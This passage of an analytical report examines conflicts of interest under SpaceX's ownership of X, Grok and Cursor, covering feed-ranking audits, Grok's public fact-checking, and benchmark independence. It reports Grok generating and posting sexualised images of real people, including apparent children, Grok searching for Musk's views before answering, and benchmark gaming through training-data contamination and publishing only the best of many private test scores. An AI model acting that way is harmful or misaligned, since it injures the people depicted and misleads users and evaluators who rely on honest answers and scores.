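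Someone could make a rougher comparison by looking at how Cursor weighted its users' reactions before and after SpaceX bought it, but SpaceX holds the records. Even before the sale, Cursor owned both the Composer model and the editor, and it had begun working on models with SpaceX before the sale closed. A change in the weighting would therefore show at most what a new owner added to an existing conflict.

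## A social network that ranks, checks and polices posts with its owner's model

X uses Grok for more than its chatbot. Software derived from Grok ranks the posts in people's feeds, Grok replies publicly when users ask whether a post is true, and X's code uses it to label spam and violent posts. SpaceX therefore runs its own model on a platform where millions of people discuss that model, its rivals and Musk.

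### How X assembles a feed

X's default feed, For You, combines posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited the code X released in September 2025, describe four stages. When someone opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 posts. A ranking model predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost each one. Filters, some of which run before the ranking, remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user or flagged by X as unsafe. Finally, the software mixes the remaining posts with ads and suggested accounts.

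The software combines the predictions for each post into a score:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the chance of one reaction, and each w is the weight X gives that reaction. Blocking an author or reporting a post has a negative weight. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists some of the weights from 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

Suppose a provocative post has a 3% chance of a reply and a 5% chance of a like, while a holiday photo has a 1% chance of a reply, a 10% chance of a repost and a 30% chance of a like. The provocative post ranks higher, scoring 0.43 to the photo's 0.385. If X cut the weight of a reply to 5, the scores would be 0.175 and 0.30, and the photo would rank higher. Li and Gao point out that predicting reactions is forecasting, but setting the weights requires a judgement about what each reaction is worth.

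In X's 2025 code, Grok labels posts, and the labels can affect both filtering and ranking. Since January 2026, the ranking model has also used the design of Grok-1, an early Grok language model that anyone can download. X (2026) explains that the ranking model learns from what a user has liked, replied to and shared. It predicts users' actions and doesn't write answers, so a political slant in the Grok chatbot would not automatically carry over to the feed.

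### An audit of the 2025 code

The 2025 release has about 615,000 lines of code, so Bekavac and Mayer used a method they call a backwards walk instead of reading it from start to finish. They began with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code, model or data that produced it, stopping when they found the source or reached something X had not released. They also checked that the current feed software still used each piece of code, then sorted the components into four classes.

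| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The formula that converts an account's reputation into a score from 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers X uses | The penalty for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| III: interface only | A request to another system, but not how that system answers | The labels Grok attaches to posts |
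| IV: opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

The 48-hour age limit for posts is in Class I. Most of what decides a post's rank is in Classes II and III. For example, the code contains 30 weights for users' reactions, but they all default to zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere.

Bekavac and Mayer found that the release omits 13 components that the working code needs. Four are central to ranking: the two ranking models, the real weights, and the switches that turn parts of the system on or off. Three concern Grok: the system that produces its labels, the definitions of those labels, and the codes for its topic categories. The other six are the scores that match posts to users' interests, the settings for the reputation score, the list of evergreen posts, an index of evergreen videos, the source of some verification badges, and the software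 behind a video carousel.

The release still contains 36 references to settings from 2023 that the 2025 feed never uses, including filters for posts from "competitor" accounts and websites. Without the check for unused code, a reader who found those filters might have wrongly accused X of hiding its competitors' posts in 2025. The filters do suggest that Twitter's engineers had at least prepared to filter competitors in 2023.

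A preference for paid verification that was once visible in the code could now be hidden in the ranking model. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 feed no longer applies those boosts, but its ranking model receives data on whether an author has paid. The model could have learned to favour subscribers, penalise them or ignore their status, and nobody can tell which from the code.

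### Grok's 13 labels

When X turns on the Grok layer, the software attaches 13 pieces of information to each post. Four mark gore, adult content, spam and violence, and X has written a filter for each. Two more, a "low quality" mark and a "slop score", concern quality. The rest cover the post's main topic, a more detailed record of its categories, its tags, text recognition, a "sunny score", its political leaning and a combined record of Grok's annotations.

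X has not published the instructions Grok follows when it labels posts, or definitions of terms such as "slop" and "low quality", so outsiders can't check whether Grok is more likely to call posts low quality when those posts criticise Grok. The labels are off by default in the released code, which doesn't show whether X turned them on.

The political label can be left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for measurement and it "does not affect the recommendations". Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this, since no filter, score adjustment or ranking model uses the label. But the software can count how many left, right and neutral posts it showed each user and save the counts with that user's ID. This logging is also off by default.

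Such counts could have an innocent use, because a company has to measure its feed to know whether it is politically lopsided. They also record each user's political reading, which EU privacy law may treat as sensitive. Bekavac and Mayer could not determine whether X used the counts for advertising or to train other models.

The audit describes the September 2025 release, not the software running on X's servers. It can show that X wrote a mechanism, but not how often X used it or how it affected users.

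### What changed in 2026

X published a rewritten system in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, Musk had promised to release all the code that decides which posts and advertisements people see, and to update it every month. X stated that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the signals about posts that engineers had designed. The Grok-based model now learns what to recommend from users' behaviour. It still predicts different reactions separately, and the software still weights these predictions and adds them up.

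The new code was simpler to read but revealed less about whose posts it favored. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann noted that earlier versions had openly revealed preferences for Musk's posts, whereas the new version leaves the selection to a model. A line of code that doubled Musk's score would be easy to find, but the same preference learned by a model would be spread across millions of parameters. Researchers told Engadget that the January release didn't offer the kind of transparency they needed (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*).

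A May update added a small trained version of the ranking model that outsiders can run. The update also included Grox, a separate service that detects spam, sorts posts into categories and helps enforce X's rules.

On 13 August 2026, X published the actual ranking weights and much of its filtering code. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the codebase grew roughly 10 to 15 times larger. People could now look up which behaviour X rewards, which had been impossible with the 2025 release. The weight of a reply had fallen from 13.5 in 2023 to 5. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it.

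X also began testing a tool that shows users which labels it has applied to their account or posts over the past month. The tool covers only people who post regularly. Social Media Today was cautious about the release because Musk had promised regular updates in 2023 and not delivered them. Nobody outside the company can confirm that X uses the published code and weights, although a large mismatch might show up if enough users compared their feeds with the code's predictions.

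### The reach of Musk's posts

The most direct allegation that Musk used the feed for himself dates from February 2023. Schiffer and Newton reported in *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* that his post about the Super Bowl had drawn fewer views than President Biden's. They wrote that engineers then worked overnight and multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Their account relied on people inside the company and internal documents. If the account is accurate, Musk had the ranking changed for his own benefit, which view counts alone could not prove.

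Graham and Andrejevic (2024) examined possible algorithmic bias at X around the US election. They compared views, likes and reposts of Musk's posts with those of other prominent accounts before and after 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. Views of Musk's posts more than doubled, and their likes and reposts also rose more than those of the other accounts. Republican-leaning accounts gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones, but not likes or reposts.

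A change in X's ranking could explain this pattern, but so could the news. A gunman tried to kill Trump on the same day, and Musk's endorsement made Musk a central figure in the election. The comparison with other accounts controls for general growth in X's traffic, but none of those accounts belonged to a billionaire who had just endorsed a candidate. The gap between views and likes on Republicans' posts fits a change in the ranking better, since people who sought out those posts would probably have liked more of them. Graham and Andrejevic described the bias as potential because they had no access to X's code or records.

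### How the feed affects politics

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment published in *Nature*, gives stronger evidence about the feed as a whole. The researchers randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the For You feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to For You moved towards conservative positions on some questions, such as the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

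This asymmetry probably arose because For You led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they returned to the chronological feed. The experiment did not detect a change in which party people identified with. Because people were assigned to feeds at random, the experiment shows that the feed caused the shifts in opinion. But it did not compare different owners, and it doesn't show whether anyone at X wanted that result.

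Twitter's ranking leaned the same way before Musk bought the company. In a study that Bekavac and Mayer cite, Twitter found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Some of the later bias may therefore have come from the system Musk inherited.

For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 descriptions of a person, each with a fixed age, location and political views. The model read posts and decided whether to like them, follow their authors, look at the replies or move on. The researchers collected over 200,000 views of posts and compared each account's For You feed with its chronological Following feed.

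For You contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the Following feed. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning accounts. Simulated users may react differently from people, but both feeds served the same accounts, so odd behaviour by the language model can't easily explain the difference between the feeds. The audit measured posts over the 24 days immediately after an election that Republicans won, when they had more to celebrate.

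A ranking system that rewards engagement could produce some of this without any political instruction. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that X prioritized engagement and showed self-identified Democrats more posts designed to provoke anger. 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the exact reason is unclear. One possibility is that Democrats found more to be angry about on X and reacted to it, which led the system to show them more.

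Li and Gao propose a similar explanation for the spread of unreliable news. Among posts about the 2024 election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility ones. Because X adds its predictions together, many quick likes can make up for a lack of replies. In their simulation of the 2023 system, changing the weights barely reduced the advantage of unreliable posts and sometimes increased it. Holding back posts that were unlikely to draw enough replies and quotes reduced that advantage without lowering engagement.

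The paper treats replies as a sign of thought, which seems generous because many people reply in anger. Still, its simulation shows that a rule can favour one kind of post even if it contains no reference to politics or credibility. The owner is responsible for keeping such a rule, but keeping it isn't evidence that he chose it to favour those posts.

The *Nature* experiment, Graham and Andrejevic's analysis and the audit by Morosini and colleagues all used data from before X adopted the Grok-based ranking model, so they can't show whether that model made the feed more or less biased.

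### Grok as a public fact-checker

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag @grok in a conversation and get a public reply. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 such requests from March to May 2025, together with Grok's replies. A language model sorted the requests by purpose, and its classifications agreed reasonably well with those of two human assistants.

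Users asked for information in about 36.6% of the requests and asked Grok to check a claim in 17.8%, or 54.4% in total. Most of the other requests were for an opinion, a joke, a chat or a picture. Four in five requests were replies to an existing conversation, and 77% of the users asked Grok only once. The study covers the first three months, when many people were probably trying Grok out.

Grok usually answered within three minutes, but the median reply had only 44 views and no likes, so a typical reply reached few people besides the person who asked. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok, and Grok's replies in that collection averaged 39 likes. The two studies chose their conversations differently, but an average that high also suggests that a small number of replies attract most of the attention.

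X has another fact-checking system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections. X displays a note only after contributors who have rated notes differently in the past agree that it is helpful. Bobek and colleagues found that volunteers had written notes on 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about, and that contributors rated 18.8% of those notes helpful enough to appear.

Helpful notes took a median of 21 hours to appear, and in 85.7% of those cases someone had asked Grok first. Posts that drew more questions to Grok were not significantly more likely to receive a helpful note, so the two systems seem to operate mostly independently. Grok is faster, but SpaceX can change Grok's instructions at any time. A Community Note needs the agreement of people SpaceX doesn't employ, although SpaceX still writes the rules for counting their votes.

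Grok's speed is less useful if its answers are wrong. Bobek and colleagues did not test accuracy, but they cite Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), who found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time. This figure can't be used to work out Grok's error rate on all questions, because fact-checkers sometimes disagree with one another and tend to choose disputed claims. But it does make Grok a poor substitute for a fact-checker on the claims where people most need one. The figure is for 2025, and SpaceX has released several newer models since.

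Migliarini and colleagues found that people often treated Grok as a referee in political arguments, including disputes about vaccines, the war in Ukraine and Nigerian elections. Grok's conflict of interest matters most when someone asks about its owner. In one published exchange, a user asked why X was restricting opposition accounts in Turkey. Grok answered that X was complying with Turkish law to avoid a ban and that this served President Erdogan's censorship goals, despite Musk's stance on free speech. One exchange can't establish how Grok usually talks about Musk, but it shows that nothing reliably stopped Grok from criticising him or X.

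### Searching for Musk's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within days, users noticed that when they asked for its view on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. Grok looked up what Musk had written about the conflict and then replied "Israel".

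Willison found no instruction that told Grok to do this. He thought Grok had probably inferred that Musk's views were relevant because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, saying Grok had reasoned that an AI had no opinions of its own and had searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match their views. xAI changed Grok's instructions to tell it to rely on its own analysis.

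Musk's opinions could have influenced Grok's replies in this episode even though an investigator looking for an order from him would have found none. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX unit that develops Grok, now publishes the @grok account's instructions alongside the code for X's feed. That makes a deliberate order easier to spot, but habits learned in training don't appear in the instructions. Users noticed this habit because Grok displayed its searches, which let them see the influence before they read the answer.

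### Sexualised images

In late December 2025, X made it easier to edit pictures with Grok. Users began replying to photographs of women, and in some cases children, asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly from its own account. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X had sued the group over its research, and a judge dismissed the case in 2024.

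X now had to police images made by its owner's model. In early January, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X said it removed illegal material, permanently suspended the accounts responsible and worked with the police. On 9 January it limited image requests to @grok to paying subscribers, a step the British government called insulting to victims. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, including for subscribers. Musk said the same day that he knew of no naked images of children made by Grok.

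In its defence, the company held users responsible. Users did ask for the images, and some of those users broke the law. But a person who uploads an illegal picture has to obtain it first, whereas Grok made these pictures on request and published them. X could have stopped these images by turning off one feature, which it can't do when thousands of strangers upload their own pictures. Turning off the feature would also have deprived SpaceX of a selling point for Grok, a reason to hesitate that an independent social network would not have had.

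The delay alone doesn't prove that ownership made X slower, because social networks are often slow to act on abuse by people they have no connection with. A fair test would compare the delay with how long X took to act against another company's bot that posted similar images at a similar rate.

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large online platforms, into whether X properly assessed Grok's risks before making it available in the EU. It also extended an older investigation of X to cover the switch to Grok-based recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer, whose paper cites material from as late as September 2026, mention the Grok investigation but no decision. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for its paid checkmarks, advertising records and failure to give researchers access to data,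 none of which concerned Grok.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing such images. These cases concern whether the companies broke the law, and they may never settle whether X treated Grok more leniently than it would have treated another company's model.

### Whether X protects Grok's reputation

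No public evidence shows that X promotes praise of Grok or hides criticism of it. Bekavac and Mayer report no rule in the 2025 code that favours Grok's replies or demotes posts about its mistakes. They could not rule out such treatment in their audit because X had not released the ranking models or the definitions of Grok's labels.

The best numbers on how Grok's own posts perform are slight evidence against X boosting them. When Migliarini and colleagues compared replies within the same conversations, Grok's received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's. If X were heavily boosting Grok's replies, they would probably do better. But likes and replies don't measure how many people X showed a post to. Grok's neutral tone may give people less to react to, which could hide a boost.

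Criticism of Grok has also spread widely on X. Users there publicised Grok's searches for Musk's opinion and its sexualised images, and the company responded to both. X therefore didn't suppress those complaints completely, but it's unclear how far they would have spread on a network with no stake in Grok, and a complaint that X had suppressed completely would be hard to cite.

The nearest documented case involved Grok's instructions rather than X's feed. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. The change protected Musk, the model's owner, but did not shield Grok from criticism by X's users.

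Researchers could test the feed by adapting the method of Morosini and colleagues. They would set up accounts that follow people who complain about both Grok and ChatGPT, then compare each account's Following and For You feeds. Suppose complaints about each chatbot made up 2% of posts in Following, but in For You complaints about ChatGPT made up 3% and complaints about Grok made up 1%. X would be increasing the share of complaints about ChatGPT by half and halving the share about Grok. To check that the complaints about ChatGPT weren't simply more popular, the researchers would also have to compare posts with similar numbers of likes and replies per view.

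X now lets some users download the labels on their posts, so they could add to the evidence. If critics of Grok and critics of ChatGPT pooled their files, they could see whether X applied restrictive labels to one group more often. A difference in labels would be easier to trace to X than a difference in view counts, because X's own systems apply the labels, while view counts also depend on what other users do.

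## Who writes, runs and pays for the tests

People choose a benchmark's tasks and decide whether to publish the result, even though a benchmark score can look more objective than the reputation a chatbot gets on a social network. Evaluation independence is the degree to which those who write, run, pay for and publish a test have no stake in its result. A test can be independent in only some of these respects.

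The people who write the tasks decide which skills count, and the people who run them choose settings such as each model's time limit and tools. A company that pays for a test can stop paying if it dislikes the results. Anyone who has seen the answers can train a model on them, on purpose or by accident. Control over publication may matter most, since Oostrom found that selective publication explained most of the advantage that sponsors' drugs had in psychiatric trials.

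The table applies these questions to five tests. CursorBench is Cursor's coding benchmark, and Arena is a website where visitors vote on models' answers. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems. SWE-Bench Pro is a coding benchmark from the data company Scale AI, and Game Arena is a series of contests between models on Kaggle, Google's data-science site.

| Test | Who writes the tasks | Who runs them | Who pays | Who sees the answers | Who decides on publication |
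|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | Cursor, from its engineers' own requests | Cursor | SpaceX | Cursor, which also helps train Grok | Cursor |
| Arena | Visitors to the site | Arena | Investors, and AI companies that buy its evaluations | No fixed answers, but developers receive some requests and votes | Arena, though developers can withdraw unreleased models |
| FrontierMath (original problems) | Mathematicians hired by Epoch AI | Epoch AI and OpenAI, separately | OpenAI | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most problems | Each for its own results |
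| SWE-Bench Pro | Scale AI | Scale AI, and developers testing their own models | Scale AI, 49% owned by Meta | Anyone for the public tasks, Scale AI for the rest | Scale AI and the developers |
| Game Arena | Kaggle and Google DeepMind choose the games | Kaggle | Google | No hidden answers, because the models play each other | Kaggle |

None of the five is independent in every column, and independence alone wouldn't guarantee a good test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half relied on a disputed definition of the skill they were supposed to measure, or gave no definition.

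### How CursorBench works

Cursor built CursorBench to compare models for its own products and explained it publicly in March 2026. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes where the tasks come from. A tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that led a model to write it. Cursor's engineers use AI models in their daily work, so each traced request is a realistic task, and the code they kept shows what a good solution looks like.

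Many of the tasks are deliberately vague. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one that consists of an error report and the word "fix". Another attributes the error to the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model challenges the mistake. Public benchmarks usually contain clearer problem descriptions than programmers give. Cursor built its own benchmark after noticing that public scores no longer matched what programmers thought of the models.

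CursorBench's tasks come from Cursor's engineers working on the company's own code, so a model that suits their habits may do less well elsewhere. Outsiders can see each model's score, average cost and number of steps, along with a short list of changes to the test, but they can't rerun it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also displays the results, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard rather than measuring them independently.

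### Cursor's code in Grok's training data

Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 together and released it before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. The training data included trillions of tokens recording how people use Cursor. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the data also accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own codebase. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor did not know how large. Cursor left the score out of the launch results, removed the code from the data for future models and began work on a larger update to the test.

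This is contamination, meaning that test material, or material close to it, is in a model's training data. A model trained on Cursor's code may have already learned where each function is and how the parts fit together, while a rival has to search the code for this during the test. That helps even if the snapshot predates the correct solution. If the snapshot includes the solution, the model may have memorized it.

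Grok 4.5's CursorBench result was omitted at launch, but Cursor published it elsewhere. Its CursorBench 3.2 ranking lists Grok 4.5 at 66.7%, with an asterisk and a warning about the contamination. Anthropic's Fable 5 was first with 70.5%. Cursor's product page for Grok 4.5 also includes CursorBench in its results.

An outside test suggests that the advantage could have been large. On DeepSWE 1.1, another coding benchmark, Grok 4.5 scored 53% and Fable 5 scored 70%, according to handyai's *Model Drop*. That gap of 17 points compares with less than 4 on CursorBench. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, and Grok 4.5 may also have been better at working with Cursor's tools, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

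The pattern reversed with Grok 4.7. In Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the new model scores one point more than Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE (71% to 70%) but 5.5 points less on CursorBench 4.0 (46.3% to 51.8%). One would expect this if the leaked code had helped Grok 4.5 and Cursor then removed it. But Cursor had also added new, longer tasks to CursorBench in the meantime, which could have caused the same reversal.

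Cursor deserves credit for the disclosure, because outsiders had neither the training data nor the tasks and so had no practical way to discover the problem. Common control also made this kind of accident more likely. Any developer can accidentally train on a public benchmark downloaded from the web, but a private benchmark based on a company's own code is most likely to leak into a model that the same company helps to train.

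### The latest ranking

Rivals' models still lead in CursorBench 4.1. Google's Gemini 4 Neon is first with 65.4%, and the best Grok result is 48.6%, for Grok 4.7. That result ranks 22nd, but the ranking lists most models several times, at different reasoning settings. If each model counts only once, at its best setting, Grok 4.7 is eighth out of twelve, behind seven models from Google and Anthropic.

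Grok does not look especially cheap either. Grok 4.7 costs an average of $10.19 per task at its best setting, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scores 54.5% for $3.87 at one of its lower settings.

The ranking includes no GPT-6 models, probably because OpenAI did not supply them to Cursor until the agreement of 2 December. A programmer therefore can't use the ranking to compare Grok with OpenAI's newest models, and Grok might rank below eighth if they were included.

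### What it means when the owner's model loses

Grok's eighth place on CursorBench 4.1 is good evidence against the crudest kind of favouritism, which would be rigging the test so that Grok wins. The result also supports the claim that Google's and Anthropic's best models are better than Grok at these tasks, because any bias towards Grok would make their lead look smaller than it is.

The result is much weaker evidence about a moderate bias. If Cursor's choice of tasks adds five points to Grok 4.7's score, the model would score 43.6% without them and finish tenth instead of eighth, which few people would notice. Grok would need about 17 extra points to reach first place, and programmers who use several models every day would probably notice that it was not that good.

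A biased test could also favour Grok over its closest competitors without disadvantaging the leaders. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol make this hard to rule out. On CursorBench 3.2 it scored 67.2%, slightly above the contaminated Grok 4.5 and only 3.3 points behind the leader. On CursorBench 4.0 it scored 41.7%, 4.6 points behind Grok 4.7 and 16.1 points behind the leader. On DeepSWE, however, it is still slightly ahead of Grok 4.7 by Cursor's own figures.

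Version 4.0 introduced long tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol may be worse at those. The score of Composer 2.5, one of Cursor's own models, fell even further in the same revision, from 56.1% to 27.7%. That counts against the idea that Cursor revised the test to help itself. But Composer was an older and cheaper model by then, and SpaceX had more to gain from Grok's reputation. An outsider would have to see the new tasks to know whether they were a fair choice.

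Scores also changed later, when Cursor gave models more time and modified some tasks in version 4.1. Grok 4.7's best score rose by 2.3 points, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained 3.6 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 lost 1.1. Cursor warns that small differences may be due to chance. The changes show that a sensible decision about a time limit can shift a score by as much as the gap between two neighbouring models, though they don't look like favouritism.

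SpaceX has a financial reason to keep the ranking honest. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reports that Cursor earned $608 million in revenue between the purchase in August and the end of September. Programmers pay for Cursor partly because it offers models from several companies. If they stopped trusting Cursor's advice about those models, SpaceX could lose more than it gained by promoting Grok.

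Anthropic has called Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major developer's models. Anthropic had its own reason to praise Cursor, since its Fable 5 model was then in first place with 72.9%, apparently on an earlier version of the test. Selling everybody's models makes Cursor fairly neutral between Anthropic and Google, but it gives less assurance about comparisons between either of them and Grok.

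Anthropic also reports that when Fable 5 did unusually well, Cursor's engineers suspected cheating, read through its reasoning and concluded that it had solved the problems properly. This precaution is fair only if Cursor applies it to every model, because checking only rivals' surprising successes would favour Grok in the ranking. Nothing suggests that Cursor checks selectively, and its engineers did find the problem with Grok 4.5.

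### How Arena ranks models

Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, leaves the tasks and the judging to its visitors. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same mathematics that developers use for reward models. On Arena's scale, if two models have scores R_A and R_B, the chance that A's answer wins is:

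1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%. Small gaps in score therefore reflect differences that most visitors would never notice, but they can determine which company can claim first place.

AI companies don't choose Arena's questions, which removes one of the main ways to steer a test. But Arena decides how often visitors see each model, and developers can test unreleased models there under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined both practices using data on 2 million votes and 243 models.

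Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they abandoned. The researchers found no private tests by university laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On each company's busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of votes, compared with 3.3% for the small developer Reka. Companies whose models appear more often get more data for training. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 freely downloadable models shared 29.7%.

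Singh and colleagues tested whether such data helps by training a model on different mixtures of text. When they increased the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other skills improved little.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes models that Arena ranks. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that Arena showed their own model unusually rarely. The critics therefore also had a conflict of interest, so it makes sense to compare their numbers with Arena's.

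### Picking the best of many versions

A company that privately tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score can raise its score even if no version is better than the others. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some versions will score higher by chance.

Suppose a company tests several equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single version's score would be accurate on average, but the highest of 10 scores would average about 15 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 20. An extra 20 points would make the model appear to beat an equally good competitor in 53% of votes instead of 50%.

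A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic. For a model facing well-matched opponents whose scores are already known, the standard deviation is roughly 347/√n, where n is the number of votes. That gives 10 points at about 1,200 votes and about 6 at 3,000. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other companies' entries, or other versions of them, ranked between the two copies. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

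LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since with margins of about 20 points on each score, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company needs only ordinary noise to benefit from choosing its best score, so the reply doesn't answer the criticism.

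Arena was more persuasive about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations had suggested gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, objected that such results depend entirely on how much the researchers assume the scores vary. Arena's own simulation found a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the calculation above.

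The larger figures could still be right if the versions differ in quality. A company that tests ten quite different versions and releases the best one may gain 50 points, and much of that gain would be real. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true as long as the public gets the same model and what pleases Arena's visitors also helps other users.

New votes gradually correct a score inflated by luck. After the criticism, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. Suppose the winning version had 1,200 early votes and a score 20 points too high. If Arena combined those votes with 2,000 new ones, the score would still be about 7.5 points too high (20 × 1,200/3,200). Counting only the new votes would remove this error.

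On the other points the evidence is mixed. Arena said its rules on private tests had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. It acknowledged showing the best models more often, to give visitors better answers. That motive is reasonable, but the practice also gives more data to companies that are already ahead. ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI model judges the answers, so the experiment does not show how much Arena data would raise a score based on human votes.

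### Arena's customers and its newer rules

Meta's Llama 4 entry caused a separate problem, because the version that did well on Arena was not the one people could download. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in Branford and Kraft). Meta didn't own Arena, so a company can exploit a test that it doesn't control.

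Arena's rules are now stricter. Under the policy it updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), a developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the model is not public within two weeks of the score, or differs from the one tested, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the public version. This deals with the Llama 4 problem, in which the tested model differed from the released one, but developers can still try many versions first. Arena still tells visitors that the models with code names are versions that companies are choosing between.

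Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and became a company in April 2025. It sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its visitors. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026, less than a year after it began. Customers pay for what they use, so they can easily reduce their spending.

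In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI.

No AI developer owns Arena, so it has no model to promote. But some of the companies it ranks are also its customers, just as auditors are paid by the companies they audit. A company that disliked its ranking could buy fewer evaluations. The pressure may be weaker than it was on Arthur Andersen, because Arena has many customers with opposing interests, and favouring one would anger the others. All of them might still prefer rules that suit large developers, such as generous limits on private testing. Competition offers little protection, since Arena's only direct rival,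 Yupp, closed in March 2026.

### FrontierMath, Scale AI and Kaggle

OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems, which Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. The public learned of the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3 and reported that the model had solved about 25% of the problems. The previous best was around 2%. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until then, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

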